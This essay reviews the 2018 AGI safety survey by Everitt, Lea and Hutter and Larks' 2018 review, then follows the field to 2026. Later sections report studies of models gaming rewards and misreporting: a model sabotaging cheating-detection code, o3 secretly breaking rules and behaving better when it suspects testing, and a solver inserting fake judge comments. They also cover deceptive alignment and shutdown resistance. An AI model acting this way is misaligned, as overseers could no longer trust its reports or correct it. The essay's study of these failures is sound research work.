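# The 2018 "AGI Safety Literature Review" by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, and what became of the field it described

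## The survey and how it organised the field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as intelligent as a human across a broad range of mental tasks. Researchers in AGI safety study how such a system could do serious harm and look for designs that would prevent it. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, surveys that research as of spring 2018. All three listed the Australian National University (ANU) as their affiliation. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that underlies much of their thinking about AGI. Everitt had published on several of the problems the survey covers and had co-written one of the research agendas it compares, a set of test problems from the AI laboratory DeepMind.

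Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote for newcomers to AGI safety and for mainstream AI researchers who wanted an overview of it. Many of those readers doubted that AGI would ever exist, so the three began by defending the subject. They argued that it can be worth preparing for AGI even if it is improbable, as cities do for earthquakes, and they thought the chance of AGI was more than small. They also found it interesting in its own right to ask how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

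The last extensive survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, was published in 2014. Over the next four years the field grew a good deal and several groups published research agendas, so an update was due.

Everitt and colleagues posted a long version of the update on the preprint server arXiv in May 2018. It has 20 pages of text and 13 of references. In July they presented a nine-page version in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They kept the same argument and order of topics but cut the passages on decision theory, the choice of a moral theory, designs modelled on the human brain and "boxing" (confining an AGI so that it can barely affect the world). They also reduced the forecasts of AGI to one sentence and kept only 33 references, referring readers to the long version for the rest.

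### AGI as an agent with a goal

How does one study the safety of a machine whose design nobody knows? Everitt and colleagues answered by treating AGI as an agent: something that observes its surroundings and acts on them in order to reach a goal. Their starting point was a definition of intelligence that Hutter had published in 2007 with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Informally, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, Legg and Hutter give each agent π a score:

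Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward has a fixed upper limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, it gets about a thousandth of the weight.

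AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No real computer could do this, because the length of the shortest program for an environment is uncomputable. AIXI is useful as a limiting case that researchers can prove theorems about. By 2018 they had extended it to agents that modify themselves, tamper with their own observations, or share a world with others like them.

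The definition doesn't refer to human beings, so people and programs can be measured on the same scale. Everitt, Lea and Hutter judged every AI system of 2018 less intelligent than a person by this measure, because each could reach its goals only in a narrow domain such as driving or Atari games. But they saw a trend towards generality, and pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered several board games.

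They valued the definition mainly for what it implied about control. If two agents in the same environment have incompatible goals, the one better at achieving goals will typically prevail. An AGI that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs is therefore dangerous, whatever those goals are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, an AGI built to make paperclips, or to compute digits of π, would apply its intelligence to that task and would not conclude that the task was silly. Everitt and colleagues traced the idea to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. The thesis implies that designers have to give an AGI good goals deliberately, because intelligence alone would not ensure them.

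Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had both argued that agents tend to pursue similar means however much their final goals differ. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it improves itself, acquires resources, stays in operation and keeps its goal unchanged. These instrumental goals explain why an AGI might resist being switched off even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. There are exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite itself to always honour contracts so that others would be more willing to deal with it.

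The "AGI Safety Literature Review" acknowledges what AIXI leaves out. Standard probability theory treats an agent as if it knew every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no physical machine does. Everitt, Lea and Hutter had high hopes for a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The theory assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, such as the fiftieth digit of π, before anyone has computed them.

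The "AGI Safety Literature Review" summarised a 2017 private communication in which Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), argued that an AGI need not be an agent. AI tools already do part of AI research and development. If they did more and more of it, the whole process could become superhumanly intelligent even though no component planned towards a goal of its own. Developers who avoided building agents with long-term plans might then avoid some of the dangers.

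Drawing on Bostrom and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, the survey replies that a tool becomes more useful with every task its owner hands over to it, so owners will keep handing over tasks, especially if several organisations are competing. It argues that someone will therefore build an agent even if a tool would have been safer. This grants Drexler that safe tool AI may be possible, and rests on a prediction about what developers will do. The survey adds that a system made up entirely of specialised tools might also behave like an agent as a whole, but gives no example. After two paragraphs on the exchange, it treats AGI as an agent, so its account of the problems depends heavily on the prediction that developers will build agents.

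### Nine agendas, seven clusters

"AGI Safety Literature Review" maps the field by the research agendas of the groups working in it. A diagram shows nine agendas, with connections between related problems. Everitt, Lea and Hutter took six of the agendas from published documents and inferred the other three, for ANU, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, from each group's recent papers.

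| Agenda | Problems in the diagram |
|---|---|
| MIRI, agent foundations | value specification, error-tolerance, reliability |
| MIRI, machine learning | ambiguity detection, human imitation, informed oversight, generalisable goals, conservative concepts, impact measures, mild optimisation, instrumental incentives |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | validity, control, verification, security |
| OpenAI and others | safe exploration, reward corruption, scalable oversight, distributional shift, negative side effects |
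| DeepMind | reward gaming, negative side effects, self-modification, interruptibility, absence of a supervisor, adversaries, distributional shift, safe exploration |
| UC Berkeley | continual, shared and adversarial learning; robust and explainable decisions; secure enclaves; AI architectures |
| ANU | reward or data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification, decision theory |
| CHAI | reward learning, corrigibility |
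| FHI | reward learning, interruptibility, data corruption, side effects, oracles, distillation, safe exploration |

The agendas differ in how far they look ahead. MIRI's agent foundations programme is mathematics about how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The OpenAI and DeepMind documents, like MIRI's other agenda, restate worries about AGI as problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on. "AGI Safety Literature Review" says that in the UC Berkeley agenda the link to AGI had "all but vanished". The agendas also share a good deal under different names. "Corrigibility", "interruptibility" and "error-tolerance" all concern whether people can stop or correct a system, and at least one of these terms appears in five of the nine boxes.

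From these overlaps Everitt and colleagues drew seven clusters of problems:

- Value specification: how to give an AGI the goals that its designers want it to have. It takes in reward gaming (scoring well on a badly written reward function without doing what was intended), reward corruption (interfering with the reward itself or with the data behind it) and negative side effects.
- Reliability: how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals it started with, even if it can modify itself. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word.
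- Corrigibility: whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design or shut it down.
- Security: how to protect an AGI from adversaries, including people who feed it inputs designed to mislead it.
- Safe learning: how to avoid fatal mistakes during training, when an agent has to try things out, and after it, when the world may no longer resemble the training data.
- Intelligibility: how to build agents whose decisions people can understand. Most researchers now call this interpretability.
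- Societal consequences: the legal, economic, political and military effects of AGI. Only the FLI agenda was broad enough to cover them.

Other problems had attracted less work. An AGI might create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, that would keep running after people shut down the original. A system running as many copies at once is also hard to describe as a single agent. The usual theory cleanly separates an agent from its environment, but a robot is part of the world it acts on.

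Another problem came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and concerns the universal distribution, which AIXI uses to weight hypotheses by program length. Some of those hypotheses describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might have reason to influence anyone who bases decisions on the distribution. Everitt, Lea and Hutter called it unclear how far this would affect any practical agent. These four problems are in both versions of the review. The long version adds a fifth, meta-cognition. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning can run into paradoxes related to Gödel's theorems, or may come to prefer different decision principles from the ones it has.

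Everitt, Lea and Hutter conceded that much of this might seem esoteric. They defended it by analogy with computer security, where guarding against known attacks is not enough, and added that the biggest safety problem might be one nobody had thought of yet.

The review covers the clusters very unevenly. In the long version, design ideas for safe AGI take up about seven pages, about four of them on value specification, while intelligibility gets one paragraph. Societal consequences have a separate chapter of about three pages on public policy, in which Everitt, Lea and Hutter remarked that policy specifically on AGI hardly existed.

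The page counts partly reflect how much literature there was to report, but they also follow from the picture of AGI as an agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter considered reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, the most promising route to AGI. An RL agent's goal is whatever its reward function rewards, so the reward function is the natural place to look for problems. Looking inside the network matters less if one expects to infer the agent's aims from its reward.

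### When AGI might arrive

Everitt, Lea and Hutter relied on three surveys of researchers for estimates of when AGI would arrive, whose medians fell between 2040 and 2061. The smallest, by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, polled 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and found a median of 2045 for superhuman AGI.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter described the second as a survey of 550 people, but that is roughly the number invited. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended an AGI conference, 2048 among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI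 association and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Uneven response rates skewed the combined results. The two conferences supplied two-thirds of all the answers, and many of the 72 respondents from the AGI conference would already have been committed to the idea of AGI. Only 26 of some 250 Greek researchers responded.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had the largest sample, with 352 replies from 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. It used a harder milestone, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's replies and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% 45 years after 2016, which gives the literature review's figure of 2061, so that figure is not strictly a median answer. When they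 asked some respondents a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 122 years. Because the wording shifted the forecast by 77 years, it is weak evidence for any particular date.

Researchers were just as unsure what would happen after AGI was built. An AGI that improves itself may get better at doing so, which could lead to a runaway "intelligence explosion". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, had objected that such growth might meet diminishing returns or physical limits, and that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess. Everitt and colleagues answered with Bostrom's point that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would make it hard to control in any case. In surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues, researchers leaned towards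 Walsh's view in the short term. They gave a median probability of 10% that machines would vastly surpass people within two years of reaching the human-level milestone. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median probability of 75% that this would happen within thirty years.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the question about every task to 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, fourteen years earlier than in 2016.

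More recent figures use other milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026 in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The poll defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave a median probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance would fall between 2050 and 2065, because a 50% chance overall equals 62.5% of the probability before 2100, and the experts put 50% of that probability before 2050 and 75%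 before 2065.

Legg expects AGI much sooner. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds that "minimal AGI" will exist by 2028. He means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is close to the 2018 survey's definition of AGI and far below the Institute's bar. The different definitions explain only part of the gap, because Legg also expected full AGI well before the panel's median date. He put it three to six years after minimal AGI, and said it would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories.

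### Judging what became of each area

The survey's clusters make it possible to follow the field area by area from 2018 to late 2026. The test is uptake rather than success, since developers may rely on a method that works imperfectly. An area grew if leading AI developers use its methods or if overviews of the field from 2025 or 2026 cover it substantially. It faded if neither is true. It changed form if researchers still work on the problem but no longer use the methods of 2018.

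## Larks' review of the same year, and what both reviews left out

In December 2018 a donor who writes under the name Larks published another survey of AI safety research, the "2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison". He had written similar reviews in 2016 and 2017. He posted this one on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, and on LessWrong, an older site that hosts much of the field's informal debate. Larks worked at a hedge fund, and he compared his role as a reviewer to that of a securities analyst or GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

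### Judging organisations by their papers

Larks wanted to tell donors which organisations made the best use of money. He read what each one had published since December 2017, gave his opinion of the main papers, and compared its output with its budget. He left out public outreach because he couldn't tell who deserved credit for it. He also estimated how urgently each group needed funds by dividing its cash and promised grants by the part of its 2019 budget that nobody had yet agreed to pay for.

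| Organisation | Annual budget | Reserves | Did Larks donate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.8 million | about 1.5 years | no |
| CHAI | $3 million | about 2 years | yes |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | $1 million | about 1.25 years | no |
| Ought, which studied how to split reasoning into small steps | $1 million | about half a year | no |
| AI Impacts, a forecasting group | $90,000 in 2018, $360,000 planned for 2019 | just over a year | no |
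| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $140,000 in 2018, $500,000 sought | $280,000 in hand | yes |

Larks said he would donate to CHAI and GCRI, but he wrote this decision in rot13, a code that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own view first. He was looking at CHAI in detail for the first time, and the quality and volume of its work impressed him. He compared GCRI with CSER because both mostly wrote strategy papers about several kinds of catastrophe. He wasn't sure that GCRI had produced any less than CSER, and it had spent about a seventh as much.

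The budgets were of limited help in choosing between charities. CHAI's reserves would last longer than MIRI's, but Larks never calculated output per dollar, and he admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He ruled out ANU, DeepMind and OpenAI because a small donor could hardly make a difference to them, not because of their papers.

Larks withdrew his support from MIRI over its secrecy. He had donated to it for many years and still called its work groundbreaking. But in November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because release would help safety. It had published almost nothing that year. Larks accepted that some discoveries might be dangerous to publish, and that a group short of money shouldn't feel pressured to reveal them. But he argued that a donor cannot tell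 secret progress from no progress. Large donors could read the unpublished work and vouch for it, but if MIRI had arranged this, it hadn't told him.

### The same papers, described differently

Everitt and colleagues grouped the field's work by problem, whereas Larks grouped it by organisation. The survey therefore covers side effects in one place, while the discussion in Larks' review is spread across several parts. But grouping by problem leaves no natural place to report that MIRI, the source of two of the survey's nine agendas, had largely stopped publishing.

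Larks was also much readier to judge. In May 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI posted *AI Safety via Debate*. Everitt and colleagues described it in two neutral sentences, saying that two AI systems argue over which option is better and point out each other's mistakes, which should ideally help a person decide. Larks called the paper excellent and explained why debate might work. He imagined two brilliant legal teams arguing before an ordinary jury. If a lie is easier to refute than to defend, each team does best by telling the truth, so a weak judge can get honest answers from much stronger debaters.

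That argument depends entirely on lies being easy to refute, which Larks did not question, though other people were already uneasy. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, summarised a post by a reader called Vaniver, who had played several rounds of OpenAI's debate game. Vaniver became more optimistic but still worried that the method had worked only because these were toy examples.

Larks thought that Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* added little, and he complained about the many papers whose message was that machine learning could simply learn ethics. The survey lists several such proposals without rating them. Judging people in a small field was awkward for Larks, who had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at most of the groups he reviewed. He disclosed all this and showed drafts to ten of the organisations. After publication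 one of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, asked him to remove its section, and he reluctantly did.

Some of the differences arose because Larks wrote seven months later. In October 2018 Christiano and two colleagues published a paper on amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts and AI assistants help with each one. Everitt and colleagues had known the idea only from blog posts. In November DeepMind's safety team set out an agenda based on reward modelling, in which an AI system learns its reward function from human judgements. Everitt, who had moved to DeepMind by then, was one of its authors. Larks thought its ideas were mostly familiar and found DeepMind's decision to concentrate on them more newsworthy. He could also include *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, by Allan Dafoe of FHI, which he considered potentially very valuable to people starting out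 in policy.

### How readers received the survey

Larks was glad that someone else had attempted a review like his. He thought the survey was most valuable for its very short summaries of many papers, which could be "a useful launching point for research", and that a literature review could raise the field's standing. But he found little in it for people who already knew the subject, because it introduced many important points without really arguing for them. This criticism is fair for most of the survey, but not for its passages on tool AI and the intelligence explosion, which weigh the arguments on both sides.

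Ryan Carey, a research fellow at FHI who advised people on entering the field, had a different complaint. He said in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) that there were "no great lit reviews yet for safety research". A reader of the interview suggested an overview by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Carey evidently wrote the reply, since its author also corrected what he had said in the interview. He replied that the overview looked more like a research agenda, and that the survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter was the only literature review he had seen. He called the survey OK and said it covered a lot of ground, but that it was a couple of years old and he didn't find how it organised the work satisfying, though he gave no alternative.

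The survey attracted little attention on the forums where Larks was popular. On LessWrong it received 14 points and one comment, from a reader asking how it improved on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. Larks' review received 190 points and 26 comments, and the Centre for Effective Altruism awarded it first place and $999 in the EA Forum's prize for December 2018. These figures are a poor measure of the survey's usefulness, because Everitt and his co-authors were also writing for academics who didn't read such forums. Larks still recommended the survey to technical newcomers in his 2021 review, though he warned about its age.

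### Whether to push for regulation

Everitt and colleagues found almost no policy on AGI because governments rarely separated it from AI in general. Governments were mainly funding research and holding consultations. In the United States, the Trump administration had abandoned its predecessor's work on a federal framework and was focusing on military AI and cybersecurity.

The survey cites Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, who called for a global regulator, and others who feared that rules would deprive society of some of the benefits of AI and preferred more public money for safety research. It gives most space to Seth Baum, the head of GCRI, who warned that regulation could backfire by encouraging researchers to look for ways around it. Baum wanted researchers to care about safety for their own reasons. He suggested that conferences could promote it as a norm, customers such as car manufacturers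 could demand it, and people who had publicly promised to build safe AI could be reminded of the promise.

Larks was more pessimistic about regulation than Baum. He believed governments make technical policy by consulting experts, so no useful law would pass until leading AI researchers agreed that one was necessary. He thought pressing for a law before then would make agreement harder to reach. Researchers might come to see safety advocates as they saw opponents of genetically modified food, and the subject could split into hostile camps, as climate change had. He thought campaigning among the general public probably did more harm than good. He knew of only one field, nuclear power, where scientists had accepted strict safety rules fairly happily, and many of the people who first raised concerns there were scientists.

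Legislators acted before researchers agreed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closer to the concerns of the 2018 survey. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. None of these laws uses AGI as a legal category.

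Events in California give Larks' theory some support. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that divided prominent researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Newsom vetoed it and asked Li and other experts for advice. Their report came out in June 2025, and SB 53, which drew on it, became law. But SB 53 also demanded less of companies than SB 1047 did, which may explain its success just as well.

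*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the European law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, with effect from 2 December 2026. Larks had warned that safety regulations might turn out to be completely ineffective. It is too early to tell whether that is true of the high-risk duties, since nobody has had to comply with them yet.

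He was wrong about who would resist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

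David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Larks had raised the same danger in 2018, when he criticised a paper by Baum for discussing companies that play down AI risk to avoid regulation but not companies that might benefit from regulation. The objection has some force, because a rich company can afford audits more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would slow down Anthropic too. Here a developer is asking for rules and a presidential adviser is objecting, which is almost the reverse of the conflict Larks expected.

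### Problems that neither review treated as central

OpenAI released its first GPT language model in June 2018, between the two reviews. Larks didn't mention it, which is understandable in a review of safety research. But neither he nor Everitt and colleagues considered that programs trained to predict text might become the main route to general AI.

Both reviews did cite a paper by David Jilk that came close. Jilk argued that an AGI would need to handle concepts and language, because otherwise it could not draw on human knowledge or deal effectively with the world. Everitt and colleagues reported this in their chapter on forecasting, as a possible sign that AGI was near. Larks contrasted it with AlphaZero, which succeeded without any language. Neither review drew a conclusion about safety from it. As they summarised it, Jilk's argument was only that general AI would require language, which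 doesn't imply that learning to predict text would produce general abilities.

The omission affects the survey more, because its analysis starts from an agent that aims to maximise reward. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning only afterwards. Its behaviour therefore depends on much besides the reward function.

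Both reviews also left out the problem that a trained network may pursue a goal nobody specified, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may pursue any goal that led to good scores during training. Suppose that an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and that every exit in training is green. It might learn to seek out green things, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with a red exit.

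Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case they called deceptive alignment. A model with the wrong goal might understand that it is in training and that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. If it cares about what happens after training, it has a reason to behave well until it no longer risks being changed. A perfect reward function wouldn't prevent this, because the model would earn full reward the whole time.

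The idea was already circulating when the survey appeared. In the newsletter of 14 May 2018, Shah described "daemons", parts of an AI system that come to pursue a different goal during training and may eventually take over the whole system. Christiano had suggested that choosing the smallest circuit able to do a task might avoid daemons, because a daemon needs extra computation to decide whether to cooperate or mislead, but he left the question open. Shah thought daemons were unlikely in the neural networks of the time but possible in larger ones. He added that most existing research would not help, because the problem came from the training process rather than the training signal.

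People had already thought of this problem, so the warning by Everitt and colleagues about problems nobody had thought of doesn't quite excuse the omission. The survey does include a related problem, Christiano's argument about the universal distribution. Larks praised Shah's newsletter and reviewed Daniel Filan's short post on recognising agents so that nobody creates one by accident. These were side issues in both reviews.

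Researchers now have experimental evidence on the question. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. The experiment shows that a model can look aligned in one setting and not in another. It is weaker evidence of a lasting hidden goal, and the documents had made it easier for the model to learn to cheat.

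Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to train such behaviour away. They reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and they found that this awareness made it behave better. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than measured.

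Both reviews also omit tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests measure what a model could do if it tried, or if someone misused it, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which both reviews cite, considered how people might misuse AI, but neither review discusses a programme for testing each new model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

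The tests that the reviews do mention concern an agent's conduct. The survey cites a proposal by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz to monitor an agent continually with simulated ethical dilemmas, so that people could catch bad behaviour before they needed an off switch. Larks was enthusiastic about DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, and hoped that a machine-learning paper without a section on them would one day look odd. He found only one paper from the following year that used the gridworlds as well as citing them. Leading developers now publish safety test results with their major models, but they use other tests.

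One of the gridworlds, "absent supervisor", was an early example of a difficulty with all such testing, which is that an agent may behave differently when it is watched. The agent loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. A safe agent would behave the same way in both cases. The agent in the gridworld can see whether the supervisor is there, whereas a language model has to work out from context whether anyone is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, which makes it easier for a dangerous capability to go unnoticed before release.

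## Value specification: what grew and what faded

The survey covers many ideas for giving an AGI the right goals. Developers have used only one of them on a large scale, which is learning a reward function from people's preferences. Researchers still study most of the others, sometimes under new names, and a few have had almost no effect on how anyone builds AI.

### Learning from preferences

Everitt and colleagues described two main ways for an agent to learn a reward function that its designers can't write down. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert and works out the expert's goal. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues used this method in 2007 to teach an agent acrobatic helicopter flight, and it flew better than the pilot it had observed. But some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, and people often act against their own interests. The second way is to ask people which of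 two outcomes they prefer.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to do this with neural networks. The agent starts out acting more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. The agent trains on the scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces new behaviour for people to compare. If R(a) is the total reward that the model gives clip a, the predicted chance that a person prefers it to clip b is

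P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make slips even when the right choice is obvious.

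With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained by people never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The experiments also showed how a learned reward can go wrong. In one test, a program with access to the true reward replaced the human judges and gave all its feedback at the beginning. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal.

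Developers later applied the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) called pretraining, followed by imitation of good answers and then RLHF, the "dominant paradigm" for training general AI assistants. They also wrote that this approach can reward models for deceiving people into approving of bad answers, and that models have little reason to ask what the user meant because they are trained to give one highly rated reply.

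Two variants have since reduced the need for human judges. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model does the judging. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that models rival the best people in subjects where such checks exist and lag behind in others, such as creative writing and experimental design, where training still depends on ratings by experts or other models. Preference learning has grown greatly, but it is now used alongside reward functions that people write by hand, which brings back the danger that an agent will exploit gaps in those functions.

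Learned reward models have gaps too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open ones on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. On average, they scored the good answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and some models fell below that on particular tricks.

### Judging work that is too hard for one person

The survey covered several proposals for tasks that most people can't judge. Few people can compare two proofs in advanced mathematics, for example, though anyone can compare two backflips. At each step, Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents take the action that their overseer would rate most highly, rather than pursuing a distant goal. Such an agent gains nothing by disabling a camera to improve its later score, because the overseer would have to approve of disabling the camera. The agent is only as good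 as the overseer's judgement, so Christiano and Ajeya Cotra outlined ways to improve that judgement with a hierarchy of AI helpers.

Amplification is the best-known version. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that system answer the easier questions in the next round. In recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind's safety team proposed later in 2018, AI assistants help people evaluate another system's work. To rate a long program, a person might have one assistant look for security holes and another check its speed. Developers then use the person's ratings to train the reward model for writing programs.

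Approval direction has returned in a form suited to language models. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. For example, a coding agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them may learn to write easy tests. Their method rewards each step only by the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, and later results don't change that reward, so the agent no longer gains by writing easy tests. However, it also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

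Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge has attracted more experiments. Suppose an answer rests on millions of smaller claims. The judge can't check them all, but if each debater attacks the other's weakest claim, the dispute narrows to a single point that the judge can check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the original theoretical result: with optimal play, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally expect this class to be far larger than what the judge could solve alone.

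Real debaters don't play optimally. A dishonest one can make an argument so tangled that its opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the error. Theorists have made progress on this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, though only for problems that are stable enough.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate helps in training. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the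 share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the checking program, which is a small gain. Its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

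Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because otherwise the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. They think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge during training unless developers restrain them. They tested only mathematics, where a lie is easier to expose than in a dispute about values.

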